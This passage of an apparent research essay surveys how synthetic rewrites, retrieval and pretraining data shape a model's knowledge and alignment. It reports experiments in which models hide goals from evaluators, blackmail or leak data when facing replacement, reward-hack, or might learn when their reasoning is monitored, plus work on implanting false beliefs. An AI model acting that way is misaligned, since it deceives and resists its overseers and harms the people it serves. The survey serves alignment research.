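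Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous or fictional ones, or removing them, hardly changed how firmly a model accepted the claim. Extensive coverage can therefore make a model accept a false claim about as well as a true one, at least when the claim is plausible and few other documents contradict it.

### What rewriting leaves out and gets wrong

Rewriting can't supply facts that the source neither states nor implies. In the EntiGraph formula, these missing connections keep accuracy below 100 percent. If harrowgate's post doesn't settle a borderline case, the model rewriting it might add an answer anyway, and that guess would then appear in the training data as if people had agreed on it.

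Rewriting can also lose information. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) used a model to turn web documents into Wikipedia-style articles of at most 1,024 tokens. The originals averaged 1,243 tokens and the rewrites 708, so many details were probably lost. The Kimi team tries to avoid this by splitting long texts into segments, rewriting each segment and joining the results.

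An error in the source will reappear in most of the rewritings. The writing model also adds its own errors, which do more harm when many texts repeat them. If 5 percent of the 3,500 texts contain a mistake but each mistake is different, the correct version is still far more common. But if the writing model tends to take "quorum" in its usual sense, hundreds of texts might make the same mistake about too few systems taking part. This risk is greater for thinly covered concepts, because the writing model probably knows little about them beyond the source in its prompt.

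Some developers check for such errors much more than others. The Kimi team compares each rewritten passage with its source, but still lists factual accuracy as an unsolved problem. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes an earlier method, RePro, that rewards the writing model for staying faithful to the source. About 10 trillion tokens in the K2-Horizon corpus are synthetic, and *K2-Horizon* reports that the team did not verify most of them. Strict checks would have discarded too much text and reduced its variety.

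General benchmark scores can improve even when the synthetic text is flawed. Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 math problems written by each of two models, Qwen3 and SmolLM2. All of Qwen3's had separate problem and solution sections, while only 68 percent of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. Yet models trained on the SmolLM2 text scored higher, which the researchers attribute to its greater variety. Models also learn arithmetic from plenty of other text, so a few bad solutions do little damage. When a concept has only one source, there may be no other text to correct errors in the synthetic versions.

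Training on rewritten text can also weaken other abilities. Training on tables, the format that did so well overall, gave a score of 7.7 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with 9.3 for ordinary web text. For all four formats, mixing synthetic text with original text worked better than training on synthetic text alone. Mixing in ordinary text is the usual precaution and also guards against model collapse, but *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) still names forgetting as a problem that needs more work.

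### Rewriting the source or supplying it

An alternative is to give the model the source when someone asks a question. Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on their 265 articles, using a search system that picked out relevant passages. Han and colleagues later made the same comparison with a newer Llama model and a different search system.

| Method | Yang and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
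|---|---|---|
| Training on synthetic text | 56.2% | 68.2% |
| Search | 60.4% | 65.3% |
| Both | 62.6% | 69.7% |

In the first study, training gave about 80 percent of the improvement that search did. Han and colleagues initially found much the same pattern. Results from EntiGraph, Active Reading, plain rewording, and synthetic questions and answers all levelled off below those from search, even with up to 700 million tokens.

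They overtook search by mixing Active Reading documents with an equal share of questions and answers, and focusing each document on a particular question. Across two models and three sets of questions, the full method beat search in five of six cases. They suggest that documents mainly teach facts, while questions also teach a model how to recall them. In support of this, questions about medical records helped a model learn from documents about the articles, although questions about the articles themselves helped more.

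Larger models needed less synthetic text. According to the fitted curves, a model with 14 billion parameters would match search with 102 times as much synthetic text as source text, while one with 1.7 billion would need 813 times as much. For a 5,000-token explanation, that is about 510,000 synthetic tokens for the larger model and 4.1 million for the smaller one.

Searching was easy in these comparisons because the collection was small and the questions named the article and its author. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the right article was among the top results for 99.6 percent of questions, far better than web search does for obscure facts. On the other hand, the models were small, and stronger ones make better use of a text. GPT-4 correctly answered 51.3 percent of the same questions from memory and 86.1 percent when it had the whole article. Supplying the document also worked much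 better than Active Reading on the financial questions, many of which required reasoning as well as recall.

If a user has a good explanation of quorum drift and a capable model, putting the explanation in the prompt is therefore cheaper and probably more reliable than training. It also makes errors easier to fix, because the user can correct the explanation without retraining the model. Training is more useful to someone who doesn't know the concept exists and so can't search for it by name.

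*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches by training a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, each with the fact stated in the prompt, so that the model learns to treat such facts as true. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the trained model gave up the facts under repeated objections more readily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. That might be an advantage if the fact came from the only page on a subject, since the page could be wrong.

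## Choosing and writing texts about AI safety for training corpora

A developer who can turn one explanation into thousands of documents still has to choose which subjects to explain. For AI safety, the developer can add explanations of its concepts to the corpus, leave the corpus as it is, or remove the texts on AI safety it already contains. Adding explanations might make models more useful to researchers who use them to study AI risk. But much writing about AI safety describes AI systems that deceive people or escape their control, and a model trained on it might learn to behave like those systems.

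### How text about AI changes behaviour

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model on text about AI changes how it behaves. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, for roughly $35,000 per model, and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with nearly everything about AI removed. They also trained others on millions of synthetic documents about AI systems that have a tempting opportunity to misbehave. In one set of documents, the systems take the opportunity. In the other, they decline and are aligned, meaning they behave as their developers intend.

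The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators. The misalignment score is the share of scenarios in which the model picks the bad action.

The researchers based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles and podcasts, and wrote the synthetic documents to match those scenarios. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook and had no matching documents. Every model had the same post-training, and the table shows the scores before and after it.

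| Text about AI | Articles, before | Textbook, before | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Nearly all removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |

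When documents about aligned AI made up about 1 percent of the training text, the score on the article scenarios fell from 45 to 9 percent. After post-training, the gap between the models trained with and without these documents shrank from 36 points to 24. The prompt in these later tests told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Without that description, the gap was 22 points.

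Documents about misaligned AI had less consistent effects. When the researchers spread them throughout training, the model behaved better after post-training than the one trained only on ordinary text, perhaps because early exposure made the bad behaviour easier to target in post-training. When they put the documents in the last billion tokens, the model behaved worse, and post-training only partly corrected this.

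Other kinds of training can lower the score just as much. OLMo 2, a stronger open model of similar size whose developers added no such documents, scored 8 percent on the article scenarios. The documents about aligned AI also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which further training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave in general.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a similar experiment with a more capable model, comparable to o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI and a second copy on the same number about misaligned AI, then trained both to reason. The first copy behaved better on the two-option scenarios, though the gap was smaller than in the original study. In more realistic conversations and tasks, the difference mostly disappeared, and the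 second copy did better on one test about long-term human well-being.

None of these tests measures whether a model understands AI safety, because the scenarios spell out both actions and a model can choose the better one without being able to explain any of the concepts involved. The results of Tice and colleagues even suggest that behaviour can improve while knowledge gets worse. The model trained on almost no text about AI presumably knew the least about it, yet it made fewer bad choices than the model trained on ordinary text. The fall from 45 to 9 percent is therefore not evidence that synthetic documents would teach a model what quorum drift means.

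### Whether to remove safety writing

Tice and colleagues found little benefit in removing text about AI once they had added the documents about aligned AI. Doing both gave a score of 7 percent after post-training, compared with 9 percent for adding the documents alone. They don't expect to recommend filtering, mainly because they think it would make models understand AI much less well. Such models would be less useful for alignment research and less able to advise policymakers and the public about the risks.

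Other critics worry about later stages of training, which sometimes reward a model for cheating on a task, a problem researchers call reward hacking. A model trained on texts about reward hacking can identify it as a known flaw in training. Without those texts, the model may draw broader and worse conclusions about how it is supposed to behave.

The experiment's filter was also very broad. It removed any document that contained a term such as "large language model" or the name of a leading AI company, and any that mentioned a robot or an AI alongside a word like "dangerous". It removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, including a news report about a university discussion of military ethics. The researchers consider such a filter unsuitable for real products.

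People who favour filtering reply that post-training may not undo what a model has learned about how AIs behave. Developers tell their models that they are AIs, and the models may then imitate the AIs they have read about. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that the unsafe patterns a model learns from harmful text in pretraining are hard to remove later.

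Safety writing can also contain practical information that a misaligned model could use. A model that knows how researchers monitor its reasoning might work out when they are watching, and Tice and colleagues accept that filtering out such details may make sense. Kyle O'Brien, a co-author of the study, notes that without filtering, future models will read detailed post-mortems of an incident involving OpenAI, though he is unsure how much these would help a misaligned model.

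A narrower filter might avoid some of the damage. In another 2026 study, O'Brien and three colleagues removed text about how an AI could subvert safety measures and about the defences against this. Their models knew much less about subversion but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. But safety researchers design those defences, and a model trained this way would probably be poor at helping them.

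### What removal does to knowledge

The most detailed evidence that removing documents removes knowledge comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted models that could not help anyone make a biological weapon. They listed terms typical of relevant research papers and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4 percent of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4 percent in the final stage. A milder filter used a small language model to check the flagged documents in the final stage and removed only 5.0 percent of that stage's documents.

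The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject when they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options. Their scores on unrelated subjects hardly changed. Even after further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, the filtered models did worse on the removed subject than the unfiltered one.

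But filtering did little when the prompt contained the necessary information. According to a blog post on EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* study, a filtered model scored near chance without the relevant abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included it.

If the same is true of safety writing, filtering is both less harmful and less protective than it first appears. A researcher could give a filtered model the papers it needs, but a misaligned model with web access could also find them itself. However, a model that has never encountered the idea of quorum drift is unlikely to search for it.

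Developers may have an alternative to either keeping a text or deleting it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Anthropic describes a method that confines certain knowledge to separate parts of a model, which can be switched on or off. A company could switch on knowledge of oversight methods for safety researchers and leave it off for everyone else. Developers would still have to sort useful text from dangerous text, and Anthropic has called the precision of such filters an open question.

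### Documents that explain values

Some developers now write documents to teach a model the values they want it to have. These documents come closer to explaining a concept than the scenarios above do, because they give reasons as well as examples.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on synthetic documents discussing a model spec, which describes how a model should behave, and then on example conversations. In a simple demonstration, they used identical conversations to train two models to prefer certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One model had already been trained on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first model went on to prefer affordable art and transport, and the second expressed more pro-American political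 opinions.

The same method worked in a more serious test, in which a model acts as a company's email assistant and learns that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. Training on documents and then on conversations reduced the rate of this misbehaviour from 68 to 5 percent in one Qwen model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Training on conversations with written reasoning but no documents reduced it only to 48 and 14 percent.

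Li and colleagues also compared three specs that contained the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third added more detailed rules instead. Both additions improved behaviour, but the reasons were better at preventing a model from twisting its rules to justify harm. The first Qwen model twisted its rules this way in 20 percent of cases with the bare rules, 12 percent with more detailed rules, and 2 percent with reasons.

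Anthropic has used similar methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes training on documents about Claude's constitution, the text that sets out Claude's intended character. Training an experimental model on these documents and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario from 65 to 19 percent.

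Kutasov and colleagues also turned each set of documents into conversations in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with information from the documents. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the conversations. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, and that the conversations may teach them that the assistant invents answers on this subject.

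Models that recalled more of the constitution tended to behave better. More training on the documents may have caused both improvements, so the correlation doesn't prove that knowledge improved behaviour. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think, which suggests that they had partly learned the constitution as a description of somebody else.

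A company can decide what its constitution means, but nobody has the authority to decide what a research concept covers, such as whether one lax reviewer out of three counts as quorum drift.

### Writing for models

People outside AI companies can't choose the training data, but they can publish text that may end up in it. The economist Tyler Cowen (2025), in *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind*, recommends writing for AIs as well as people, partly to teach the AIs. An excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *Should you be writing for the AIs?* (2025) adds that a writer might convince models of his importance, so that they pass on his ideas more often. Cowen calls this conjecture. He also sees a chance of "intellectual immortality", since future models could imitate a writer who has left enough text.

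The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* (2025) describes a bolder argument by the essayist Gwern. He thinks text published now could influence the whole course of AI, because today's models will help produce the training data for later ones. The article also quotes Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher who doubts this. He argues that as models get better at reasoning for themselves, they may depend less on what people wrote, so the remaining influence could be small.

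Scott Alexander is also sceptical. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Writing For The AIs* (2025), he says that chatbots sometimes refer him to his own posts, and that he would be pleased if they referred other people to them too. But he calls this good work "with a time limit", because he expects models to be able to review the evidence equally well themselves within a few years. He also doubts that his arguments can change what models believe. He thinks an essay for atheism would be a tiny addition to a vast amount of religious writing, and that companies would train their models to stay neutral anyway.

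A new text adds proportionally more to the writing on a thinly covered concept than to the writing on a popular one. Millions of texts discuss religion, but only harrowgate has explained quorum drift, so a second writer would double the number of independent explanations. One page in a corpus of trillions of tokens may still have no lasting effect on the model. It is more likely to matter if a search engine finds it, or if a developer uses it as the source for thousands of synthetic documents.

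Alexander's time limit also applies to some kinds of writing more than others. A model that can prove new theorems may soon write a better survey of existing research than he can, but it can't work out what happened in an unreported experiment or why harrowgate chose a particular definition. Writing that records such things should stay useful for longer.

Some of the advice on writing for models doesn't suit rare concepts. Cowen argues that a writer can leave out background because models have already learned it. This may be true of inflation or photosynthesis. But if a writer assumed that readers know what quorum drift is, the article would be one more page that mentions the term without explaining it.

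### What a targeted collection would need

A collection of texts about AI safety should start with concepts that models get wrong because they lack an explanation. These are the concepts that models handle much better when the prompt includes a good definition. Concepts with misleading names deserve particular attention. Details that would mainly help a model avoid oversight should probably be left out.

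Several people who understand a concept should each write their own explanation of it before a model rewrites any of them, because rewriting can't add an objection that only a second expert would have noticed. Some of the texts should describe the problem before naming it, because a model trained only on texts that give the name first may fail to recall the name from a description (the reversal curse).

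The collection should probably be mostly explanations, with few stories. Tice and colleagues found that long stories about good AIs had much less effect than short documents about specific situations, perhaps because most of a story is plot and scenery. Kutasov and colleagues got good results from stories, but they were trying to shape a character, not to teach a definition.

Worked cases should include some that only look like the concept, and explain why each case does or doesn't fit. For quorum drift, one such case would be the code reviewers who reject fewer changes because the code has improved. The explanations matter because correct examples alone can teach a model little. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which an assistant avoided doing wrong, the model's rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the assistant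 in the conversations also discussed its values.

Disputed points need more care, because rewriting can make one expert's opinion look like a consensus. Writers should state who holds which view and why, and leave unresolved questions open. People on each side could write the account of their own position.

Each document should also have a label giving its source, its date and whether a model wrote it. Consistent labels could help a model learn which texts to rely on, and would let developers find and replace every document based on an explanation that turns out to be wrong. Labels might also limit the side effects of describing bad behaviour. O'Brien reports an experiment in which a 120-billion-parameter model was trained on texts in which AIs misbehave only in a special mode, marked by a new token. The misbehaviour it learned mostly stayed within that mode.

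The documents would add a modest amount of training data. At 1.75 million tokens per concept, the earlier estimate for a 5,000-token explanation, 100 concepts would take 175 million tokens. That is about four times what Li and colleagues used to teach a single spec, and half of what OpenAI used in each of its two runs. If developers added the documents late in training, they could try several versions on the same pretrained model.

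To test whether added explanations improve a model's knowledge, developers would have to leave some concepts out. Suppose they choose 200 concepts and add explanations of a random half to the training corpus. If accuracy rises from 40 to 65 percent on the explained concepts and from 40 to 45 percent on the others, the explanations account for about 20 points of the 25-point gain, and the other 5 come from the extra training in general.

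The questions should be open-ended, because multiple choice can reward guessing. In the biology benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues used, always picking the longest of four answers scored 46 percent. When they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology texts, scores often went up, possibly because the vocabulary alone helped the models guess. A safety test should therefore also include plausible-sounding invented terms, to check whether the model has learned the concepts or only become more willing to talk about them.

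Developers should also test the behaviour of the same models, since documents about misaligned AI made behaviour worse in some experiments and better in others. Predicting such effects from the documents would take less compute than training a model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an AI read training datasets and estimate how likely each was to cause particular kinds of misbehaviour. The forecasts were well above chance but not yet reliable enough to guide the choice of training data, so developers would still have to train a model on the collection to find out how it affects behaviour.
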